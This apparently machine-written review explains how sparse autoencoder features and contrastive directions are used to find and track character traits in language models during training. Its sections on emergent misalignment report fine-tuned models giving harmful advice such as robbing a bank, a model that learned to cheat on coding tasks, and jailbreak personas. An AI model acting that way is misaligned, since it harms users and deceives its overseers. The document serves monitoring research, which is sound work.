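# Combining Dictionary Features for Trait Discovery with Contrastive Directions for Repeated Measurement

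## Two ways to read character traits from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, show fairly steady tendencies that people describe as character traits. An assistant may be evasive, over-confident or sycophantic (flattering its user at the expense of accuracy). Training produces these traits and can also change them unintentionally. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) on insecure code can lead it to recommend dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

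The usual way to learn a model's character is to ask it many questions and score the answers, often with a second language model as judge. Another way is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Auditors, who check models for unwanted traits, have two main tools for this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, a large dictionary of patterns in the activations, some of which correspond to traits nobody had thought to look for. A contrastive direction measures a single trait that has already been named, and does so with little compute. The proposal examined here is to discover traits with the dictionary, then track them through training with contrastive directions.

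### Activations, layers and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it equals

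$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (a_j + m_j),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_j$ is the output of layer $j$'s attention block, which moves information between tokens, and $m_j$ is the output of its feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation that both tools take as input. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an auditor can pick one layer, often near the middle, and find there the accumulated result of everything before it.

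A single entry of that vector usually means little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Directions, which are particular combinations of all the entries, are more likely to be meaningful. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ such that the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding $\phi$ to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts work this way, from a weak version, that only some do. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, several models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single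 direction captures. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which is enough for the proposal if character traits are among the concepts for which it holds.

Training changes a model's weights, so it also changes the activations that a given text produces. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same prompts through successive checkpoints shows how the activations have changed.

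### Dictionaries

A direction is easy to use once it is known, but researchers don't know in advance which directions in activation space matter, and there may be more of them than the space has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents the extra directions by letting directions overlap slightly, which causes limited interference as long as few are active at once. If so, older techniques such as principal component analysis would miss some of them, because they find at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

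A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn many more. Its first part, the encoder, converts an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, the sparse code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Its second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ is the strength of that direction on the token at hand. A column together with its strength makes one dictionary feature (many papers say "latent"). Training adjusts the matrices over a large collection of activations so as to reduce

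$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser code. Shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder column to compensate would lower the penalty without making the code sparser, so training usually holds the columns at length one. Even then, the penalty lowers the strengths of features that are clearly present. The TopK rule avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and setting the rest to zero. Values of $K$ between 32 and 150 are common.

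Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model whose activations have 3,584 entries. On average, 128 features were active on each token. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a much larger dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million ever became active. Researchers choose a dictionary's size before fitting it, so the size is not a count of the concepts in the model.

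These features come without names, so researchers usually show a language model the texts on which a feature is strongest and ask what the texts have in common. Der and colleagues gave Claude the top 25 examples for each feature. Some of the descriptions are about style, such as "Poetic, lyrical, or literary creative writing passages", and others are irrelevant to character, such as one for the word "design" and its inflections. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a refinement that also shows the naming model texts on which the feature is weak. They then describe a check in which a language model marks which texts in a sample contain the named concept, and the agreement between these marks and the feature's actual strengths determines the name's score.

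A feature's name is still only a guess, and people readily find patterns. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that scored highest on individual coordinates of BERT, an early language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, in 82% of the sets that scored highest on random directions, and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a convincing description of a feature's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

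### Contrastive directions and trait readings

A contrastive direction starts from the name. The auditor collects activations on examples that show a trait $t$ and on examples that show its opposite, averages each set, and subtracts:

$$d_t = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}.$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the mean activation on the trait-positive examples and $\bar{h}^{-}$ is the mean on the trait-negative ones. If the examples are well matched, whatever they share (topic, grammar, format) largely cancels in the subtraction. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector.

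In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a complete procedure for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that embody it and five that contradict it. They paired every prompt with the same 30 user questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the model's reply, which gave 150 activations on each side. To choose a layer, they used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model generates text. They looked for a layer where steering changed the output strongly but left it coherent.

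Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a method that automates most of this work. The auditor supplies a trait and a plain-language description of it, and the software generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours. The persona vector is the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that do not, with activations averaged over the response's tokens instead of taken from one token before it. The researchers then tested the vectors by steering. When they added the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts, which is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the direction is related to the trait.

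Automation makes it possible to study long lists of traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from 240, with 2,400 responses on each side of every trait. A judge model scored those responses from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and the researchers dropped traits for which too few pairs of prompts moved the score by at least 50 points. This filter reflects a limit of the method, which can extract a direction only for a trait the model can act out. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which extracts vectors from successive checkpoints of a model's initial training, acknowledges that the method may miss weaker precursors of a trait in the earliest checkpoints.

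With the direction in hand, measurement is a single dot product. For checkpoint $c$, the trait reading is

$$s_t^{(c)} = \bar{h}^{(c)} \cdot d_t,$$

where $\bar{h}^{(c)}$ is the checkpoint's mean activation over a fixed set of prompts. Take a toy space of two dimensions with $d_t = (0.6, 0.8)$. If training moves the mean activation from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 3)$, the reading rises from 2.2 to 3.6. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 prompts on technical, emotional, casual and other topics, none of which mentions the traits. They extracted the directions once, from the model as it stood before fine-tuning, took readings every ten training steps, and subtracted the starting value each time. To compare different models they also divided by the size of the starting activation, because that size varied about eightfold-times-ten, some 80 times, between models.

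A reading is a position along a line and has no units of behaviour, so a rise of 1.4 does not show how many more sycophantic answers users will get. Estimating that number requires calibration, which means measuring behaviour at some checkpoints and fitting its relation to the readings. The method also measures only differences in means, which, as Shi and colleagues note, can miss a property that shows up in the spread of the activations but not in their mean.

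### The proposed division of labour

The two tools differ most in what the auditor must know beforehand. A dictionary takes in activations from any text and requires no list of traits, but it returns thousands of candidates, most of them irrelevant, which then need sorting. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, the dictionary tool runs the model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest features at every token. A smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removes features that concern syntax and positions where the active features do not form a coherent set. A contrastive direction takes in a named trait and examples of it, and returns one number per checkpoint, with no need to interpret thousands of features. But it gives no separate reading for a trait missing from the list, whether the list has seven entries or 240.

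Put together, the proposal runs as follows:

1. The auditor searches, running a dictionary over the model's transcripts or training data and picking out features that are unusually active where something looks wrong, or that separate one set of texts from another.
2. A language model names those features from the texts that activate them most.
3. The auditor validates each name on fresh texts, and by steering, and discards the ones that fail.
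4. The surviving name becomes a trait description, from which the auditor generates contrasting examples and builds a direction.
5. Every checkpoint gets a reading on that direction.
6. At intervals the auditor searches again, since training may have produced a trait for which no direction exists yet.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) is one working example of the search step. It takes preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better, and looks for dictionary features that distinguish the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Its analysis of Dolci, a widely used open dataset, revealed that training on it made a model less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

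One reason to switch tools after step three is that dictionaries have known faults. One fault is absorption. A feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a narrower feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. Another is instability. If researchers train the same dictionary twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. An auditor who is only searching can tolerate much of this, because a feature that fires on some of the relevant texts is enough to raise the suspicion. The same gaps would distort every reading if the auditor used the feature for measurement. Barez and colleagues accordingly hold that sparse autoencoders were designed for open-ended exploration, and that supervised methods are more direct once a behaviour has been identified. Peng and colleagues argue for a similar split between unknown and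 known concepts.

In practice, researchers do not always switch from dictionary features to contrastive directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of preliminary notes from its interpretability team, says that the team typically finds transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way, identifies important features active in them, and then reuses those features, for example as probes to monitor other transcripts. The features often reflect general propensities, such as distress or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). As in the proposal, discovery is followed by repeated measurement, but the team skips step four and reuses the dictionary features themselves. The team also reports that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, which is why it has tried dictionaries trained on activations averaged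 over a whole conversational turn.

Reusing the feature avoids having to write and judge contrasting examples, and it avoids the risk that a new direction captures something slightly different from what the search found. However, any absorption that affects the feature also affects the monitor, and the monitor depends on a dictionary fitted to one version of the model while training keeps changing the activations. Building a separate direction is worthwhile only if it detects the named trait better than the original feature does.

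## Benchmarks on known concepts and the case for dividing the work

In early 2025, two research groups compared dictionary features with simpler methods on concepts they had named in advance. The simpler methods performed better in both comparisons, and the case for using contrastive directions for measurement rests largely on those results. The comparisons covered both steering and detection, which means telling from the activations whether a text contains a concept. Detection is close to what a trait reading does. A method can be good at steering and nearly useless at detection, or the reverse, so a steering result is poor evidence about measurement.

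### Detection

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The ordinary probes used the whole activation at the text's last token, while the dictionary probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose mean strength differed most between the two classes of training examples. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

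The researchers expected dictionaries to help most when the training data were poor, because ready-made concepts should leave less to learn. They therefore cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. For scarce and unbalanced data, they picked the best method on validation data, once with dictionary probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. Noisy labels corrupt the validation data too, so for that condition they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. Dictionary probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, the researchers' selection method led them to choose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly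 lower than when they excluded dictionary probes.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a contrary result in 2024. Dictionary probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset, using each feature's maximum strength over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar effect at first. Dictionary probes limited to the last token won on 2.2% of datasets, and pooling over tokens raised that to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the raw-activation probes a learned way of pooling over tokens, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

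*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models. The concepts were sampled from the published list of names for those models' dictionary features, so each had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept. The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept for training. The test set had about 72 more per concept, including hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives average scores for the main methods on both of the benchmark's tasks.

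| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (a contrastive direction) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its published name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

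The two dictionary rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing a feature by its performance on labelled examples, instead of by its name, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the dictionaries' deficit came from bad names. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published names tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. An auditor who finds a feature and trusts its name is using the method in the bottom row. The 144 labelled examples used to choose a better feature are also enough to build a contrastive direction, which scores slightly higher.

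The word-count classifier, which had no access to the model's activations, scored nearly as high as the better dictionary row. Many of the 500 concepts must therefore have had a distinctive vocabulary. Sycophancy and over-confidence often don't, so the methods at the top of the table could rank differently on them.

Later work has mostly supported the negative finding on detection. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard tests of dictionary quality and found the suite of 113 tasks the most reliable. Rerunning the suite on one dictionary with new random seeds changed the score by about 0.2%, while scores on two other common measures worsened the longer a dictionary trained. But even this suite could barely distinguish close variants of one dictionary design, so it might not detect a modest improvement in dictionaries since 2025. *Readout Scaling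 Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) reports a smaller test in which researchers used 600 labelled texts to choose one feature for each class. Across nine model-task pairs, features from small trained dictionaries (1,024 features each) detected the classes no better than single coordinates of the raw representation chosen in the same way.

### Steering

In the steering half of AxBench, a judge model gave each output three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Contrastive directions beat dictionary features, but both did far worse than prompting the model to include the concept. The linear probe came second on detection but did worse at steering than either kind of dictionary feature, so steering ability is not a good guide to measurement.

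Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute part of the dictionary's poor result to the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. To find output features, they amplify each feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how much this raises the probability of the words associated with that feature. Keeping only features with high scores on this measure gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 AxBench had reported.

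Part of that gain did not come from the selection. Arad and colleagues' rerun scored 0.293 and 0.387 even without a filter, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the judge model is inconsistent. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, while AxBench averaged its other methods over all the concepts. Within the rerun, filtering still helped at both layers.

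Arad and colleagues also found that few features score highly as both input and output features. The proposal's validation step, in which the auditor discards features that fail a steering test, may therefore discard some good detectors. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, describe a personality feature that was active on 88.4% of sentences describing conscientious reactions and on 9.6% of sentences describing the opposite. Steering strongly with it in either direction barely changed the model's answers. This feature would fail the steering test but might still measure conscientiousness well.

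*Mechanistic Knobs* also contains the main result in favour of dictionaries on character itself. It studies the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe human personality, in an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. For each trait, the researchers generated 500 pairs of sentences in which people react to the same situation in opposite ways. They kept dictionary features that were active much more often for one kind of reaction than for the other, tested whether these steered the model, and chose one per trait. They compared this method with contrastive activation addition, which steers with a contrastive direction. The steered model then answered a personality questionnaire. The scores below are the share of valid answers in which it chose the option typical of someone high in the trait, with steering towards the trait (+) and away from it (−).

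| Trait | No steering | Dictionary feature (+ / −) | Contrastive direction (+ / −) | Valid answers with contrastive direction (+ / −) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 99% / 99% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 93% / 80% |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 92% / 86% |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.93 / 0.13 | 14% / 28% |
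| Openness | 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 94% / 97% |

The dictionary features moved every trait the intended way, though openness hardly moved, and at least 94% of answers stayed valid. The contrastive directions moved agreeableness and openness further, but they lowered the scores for conscientiousness and extraversion whichever way the researchers steered. For neuroticism, the model mostly stopped producing usable answers.

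The comparison put the contrastive directions at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used one fixed strength for all of them, whereas AxBench tried 14 strengths and picked the best for each concept and method. Too much strength would explain the collapse on neuroticism, where the model repeated the same sentence more than twenty times. They also chose each dictionary feature partly because it steered well, then applied the contrastive direction at that feature's layer without a similar selection process. The study shows that a carefully chosen dictionary feature can steer a character trait cleanly, at least in one model. It doesn't show that either tool measures traits better, or that either can discover them, because the researchers named all five traits beforehand and supplied labelled pairs.

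One of its side results bears on automating validation. Three psychologists and a language model separately judged whether each of 723 candidate features steered the target model in line with the trait. The psychologists accepted 138 features and the language model accepted 286. Only 103 features were accepted by both, so the psychologists did not accept nearly two-thirds of the language model's choices.

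Later research on steering has refined how features are chosen without changing the broad ranking. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best method, and that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a supervised probe often steer about as well. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the selected features at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model did not respond within the tested range of strengths, compared with 46% at a deeper layer. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to concepts with many values, such as animals and countries. Subspaces of several dimensions steered more reliably than single directions, and no method consistently beat prompting. MAxBench did not test character traits, but if a trait such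 as sycophancy takes several distinct forms inside a model, a single direction from either a dictionary or a contrast may be too simple for it as well.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

The two benchmarks of early 2025 damaged the reputation of dictionaries, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave dictionary work lower priority. Peng and colleagues accept the results but think many people drew too broad a conclusion from them. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept and the method has to find it or produce it. Dictionaries have done well in tasks where the researcher can't list the relevant concepts beforehand, such as finding which ones predict that readers will click on a headline, or which ones a model uses while it adds two numbers.

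One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied a model writing a rhyming couplet. As soon as the model finished the first line, which ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active, and the second line ended with that word. The model had apparently planned its rhyme. A researcher testing a list of concepts chosen beforehand would have had little reason to include rabbits.

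Peng and colleagues also offer a reason why a dictionary loses at detection. Its reconstruction of an activation is imperfect, so some information disappears. In terms of information theory, if $c$ is the presence of a concept, $h$ the activation and $z$ the sparse code computed from it, then

$$I(c; z) \le I(c; h),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The best possible classifier working from the code therefore can't beat the best possible classifier working from the activation.

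The inequality is true, but it explains less than it seems to. Real classifiers learn from limited data, and a representation with less information can be easier to learn from if it keeps the right part. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped sparse codes would help in this way, and it took an experiment to show that they didn't. The inequality also doesn't explain why contrastive directions did so well on AxBench, since a contrastive direction reduces the whole activation to one number and discards far more than a sparse code does. A better explanation is that the labelled examples determine which number to keep, whereas what a dictionary keeps is fixed before anyone has named the concept.

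Peng and colleagues also argue that a search for concepts can tolerate an unreliable feature, because a later check will expose a wrong hypothesis. Once a dictionary has suggested a concept, the activations are "no longer needed", since researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check whether the hypothesis holds.

This argument supports using dictionaries for discovery, but it doesn't settle how to measure traits afterwards. A judge model that reads responses could also do the measuring, and on AxBench, prompting a language model detected concepts nearly as well as a contrastive direction did (0.929 against 0.942). Using a contrastive direction to measure traits at every checkpoint therefore needs a separate justification, such as avoiding the compute needed to generate and judge responses each time. Peng and colleagues also don't rule out dictionaries for known concepts,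 and they cite Arad and colleagues as a sign that better methods may narrow the gap.

Simpler methods can sometimes match dictionaries even on discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one dictionary feature didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels in question turned out to be wrong, and the error rate was 25% according to a majority vote of three language models. Using another feature, they found that texts written by ChatGPT in a different dataset were more likely to end in a full stop than texts written by people. They later found that ordinary logistic regression led to the same discovery in both cases. They do grant dictionaries one theoretical advantage, the ability to separate many independent patterns where a classifier yields a single broad one. An auditor who doesn't know how many traits have changed needs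 that separation. Logistic regression also had labels to learn from in these examples, and an auditor at the start of a search may have none.

### From headlines to character

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a dictionary on text embeddings (vectors that each summarise a whole text), select the features that predict a target such as the number of clicks on a headline, and have a language model turn each selected feature into a hypothesis. They report that their method scored at least 0.06 higher than other methods on synthetic datasets with known answers, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. On real headlines and speeches in the US Congress, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the other methods.

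An audit of a model's character differs from the headline task in two ways. The headline dictionary describes texts, but an auditor wants to learn about the model that produced them. Transcripts also lack a score that marks something as wrong, so the auditor has to construct a contrast, for example between responses from before and after training, or between responses that human raters preferred and ones they rejected. Peng and colleagues mention a study of rater preferences in which researchers used a dictionary to find that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability. This is close to a finding about character, since training on such preferences would push a model towards the same tendencies.

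In comparisons between models, discovery does carry over to visible habits of conversation, provided that someone sorts the results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that Grok-4 asks users for more context more often than GPT-5 does, and that models differ in how often they add disclaimers. An auditor might reasonably call these habits part of a model's character. But the same search also returned backticks around code, punctuation at the ends of sentences and corrupted characters.

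It may work less well for traits with no clear marker in the text. For example, *Mechanistic Knobs* steers conscientiousness with a feature that has about 86% of its strongest activations on full stops, perhaps because the model combines information about a sentence at its end. A language model asked to name the feature from those tokens could easily call it punctuation, and a filter like AuditBench's, which removes features that concern syntax, might discard it. The tokens alone don't show whether that would be a mistake, because the ChatGPT feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found also fired mainly on punctuation and was an artefact of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues could tell that their feature had to do with conscientiousness because they already had contrasting sentences for the trait, which an auditor searching for unknown traits does not have.

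### Detection in one model and monitoring through training

A detector and a monitor have different jobs. A detector must decide about individual texts. A monitor only has to register whether a tendency has become more common, and errors on individual texts can average out. Suppose a feature fires on a share $r$ of sycophantic responses and on a share $f$ of all other responses. If a share $p$ of the model's responses are sycophantic, the feature fires on a share

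$$q = f + (r - f)\,p$$

of them. With $r = 0.5$ and $f = 0.02$, the feature misses half of all sycophantic responses. Still, if sycophancy doubles from 10% to 20% of responses, the firing rate rises from 6.8% to 11.6%, which is easy to see in a large sample. A poor detection score therefore doesn't prove that a feature is a poor monitor, although it does mean that the auditor needs more responses to see a small change.

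A monitor does need $r$ and $f$ to stay roughly constant while training changes the model. If $r$ fell from 0.5 to 0.26 during the same stretch of training, the firing rate would stay at 6.8% despite the doubling. Neither AxBench nor the 113 tasks tests this, because both measure detection in a fixed model. The nearest evidence is a test in which Kantamneni and colleagues changed the texts. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Across eight such shifted datasets, logistic regression generally held up better than dictionary probes. These tests changed the texts rather than the model's weights, but fine-tuning can alter a model's wording or tone, and a feature tied to particular wording would then lose sensitivity.

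Fitting a new dictionary at each checkpoint would not solve the problem, because many features would not recur from one dictionary to the next. An auditor who wants a continuous series of measurements has to keep one dictionary and accept that it will fit later checkpoints less well. Choosing features that recur across many training runs may help. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a dictionary built from such features was slightly better than a standard one at detecting a concept with a single feature.

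Contrastive directions don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, but those extracted before fine-tuning, like Nghiem and colleagues', can also go out of date. The formula above applies to them with average projections in place of firing rates. Contrastive directions score higher on AxBench, which is a reason to expect more precise readings from them at the start of training. Testing whether that advantage lasts requires following the same checkpoints with both tools and comparing each tool's readings with measured behaviour.

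## From a discovered feature to a repeatable direction

The best-documented case of a dictionary revealing a character trait comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studied what changes inside GPT-4o during emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code, or on bad advice in one of eight fields such as health, law and car maintenance. The copies then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, when a user asked for ways to get money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

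The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, so their search was easier than an auditor's search for an unknown trait. But they didn't know what connected car advice to bank robbery inside the model, and they didn't start from a list of traits.

### Finding the toxic persona

Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They fitted it to the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any training as a chat assistant, using 136 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training text. They then compared the chat model before and after fine-tuning, which researchers call model diffing. Both versions processed 44 questions likely to elicit misaligned answers. For each feature $i$, the researchers computed

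$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's mean strength over all the tokens. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned copies and kept the 1,000 features at the top of the ranking.

A feature can change without affecting behaviour, so the researchers next tested which features caused misalignment. They added each of the 1,000 directions to the original GPT-4o and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of the 40, they found the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and they kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment at that strength. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment.

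The most powerful of the ten features had the tenth-largest increase, so the researchers labeled it #10. It was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text, and on jailbreaks and offensive passages in chat logs. Its peak strength distinguished jailbreaks that ask the model to play a rule-breaking character from harmless prompts (AUC 0.96) and from other kinds of jailbreak (AUC 0.93). Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

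Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, and the features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. A single "misalignment" direction would have blended these tendencies.

The toxic persona feature also detected misaligned models well. The increase in its mean strength perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones, partly because the researchers had ranked features by their increase in nine of the misaligned copies. Two other results are better evidence. The feature rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions. It also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas the questions detected misalignment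 only once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues suggest that such features could provide an early warning. However, each mixture of good and bad data produced a separate model, so the experiment shows that the feature is sensitive to small amounts of bad data, but not that it rises before the behaviour does within one training run. Training a misaligned copy on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but the feature stayed above its original level. The copy may have kept a tendency that the questions didn't detect, or the feature's strength may not have a fixed relation to behaviour.

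The researchers also tested whether the search could work without questions designed to elicit the problem. They repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, again subtracting the original model's activations on the same text. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor who read through the top 100 would have found all four. However, two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, and the steering test still needed a measure of misalignment. The researchers also acknowledge that the fine-tuning was short and the misbehaviour easy to notice. Longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which are dictionaries fitted to two models at once.

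### Smaller models and whole turns

Another team partly replicated the result on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. They fitted each dictionary of 131,072 features to 500 million activations. They started their search by computing a contrastive direction, subtracting the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's at the last token before the reply. They then kept the 200 features whose directions were most similar to it. These included features for evil personas, psychological manipulation, fictional villains and sarcasm. Switching off ten selected features in each model substantially reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

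Many of the same features also became stronger in a model trained on good medical advice, but by a smaller amount. Comparing only with the original model would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the bad advice. The auditor needs a third model, trained on harmless data of the same kind, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of training on that kind of data.

Dictionaries fitted to pre-training text surfaced substantially fewer relevant features than dictionaries fitted to chat data. OpenAI's dictionary succeeded despite being fitted to pre-training text, but it was sixteen times larger. About 0.5% of the training text for the main open-model dictionaries consisted of misaligned examples, a small advantage that an auditor wouldn't have with an unknown trait.

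A character trait may be spread thinly over a whole response. On any single token, it has to compete for one of the few active places in the sparse code with features for the current word and its grammar. Der and colleagues therefore fitted their dictionary to the average activation over one turn of a conversation,

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad z = \mathrm{enc}(\bar{h}),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the turn and $\mathrm{enc}$ is the encoder. Details that vary from token to token tend to average out, while tone and topic remain.

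One of their examples is the incorrect answer that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The per-token features described digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged features included one for "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts", which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

In a broader test, the researchers showed a judge model the feature names for one turn and asked it to pick out that turn from ten candidates. The judge chose correctly 95.0% of the time with per-token features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. They also asked the judge which list described the turn's characteristics more completely, using a summary with 24 fields such as tone, persona and certainty. Anthropic reports that the judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time, and the full paper gives 79.7% for its main comparison. This preference matters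 more for finding traits, because the matching test rewards distinctive words. However, it is less reliable than the matching result, since it dropped to 50.6% when the researchers supplied the start of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format.

Averaging has another advantage for the proposal. A trait reading is linear, so it makes no difference whether the auditor projects each token and then averages, or averages first:

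$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (h_t \cdot d) = \bar{h} \cdot d.$$

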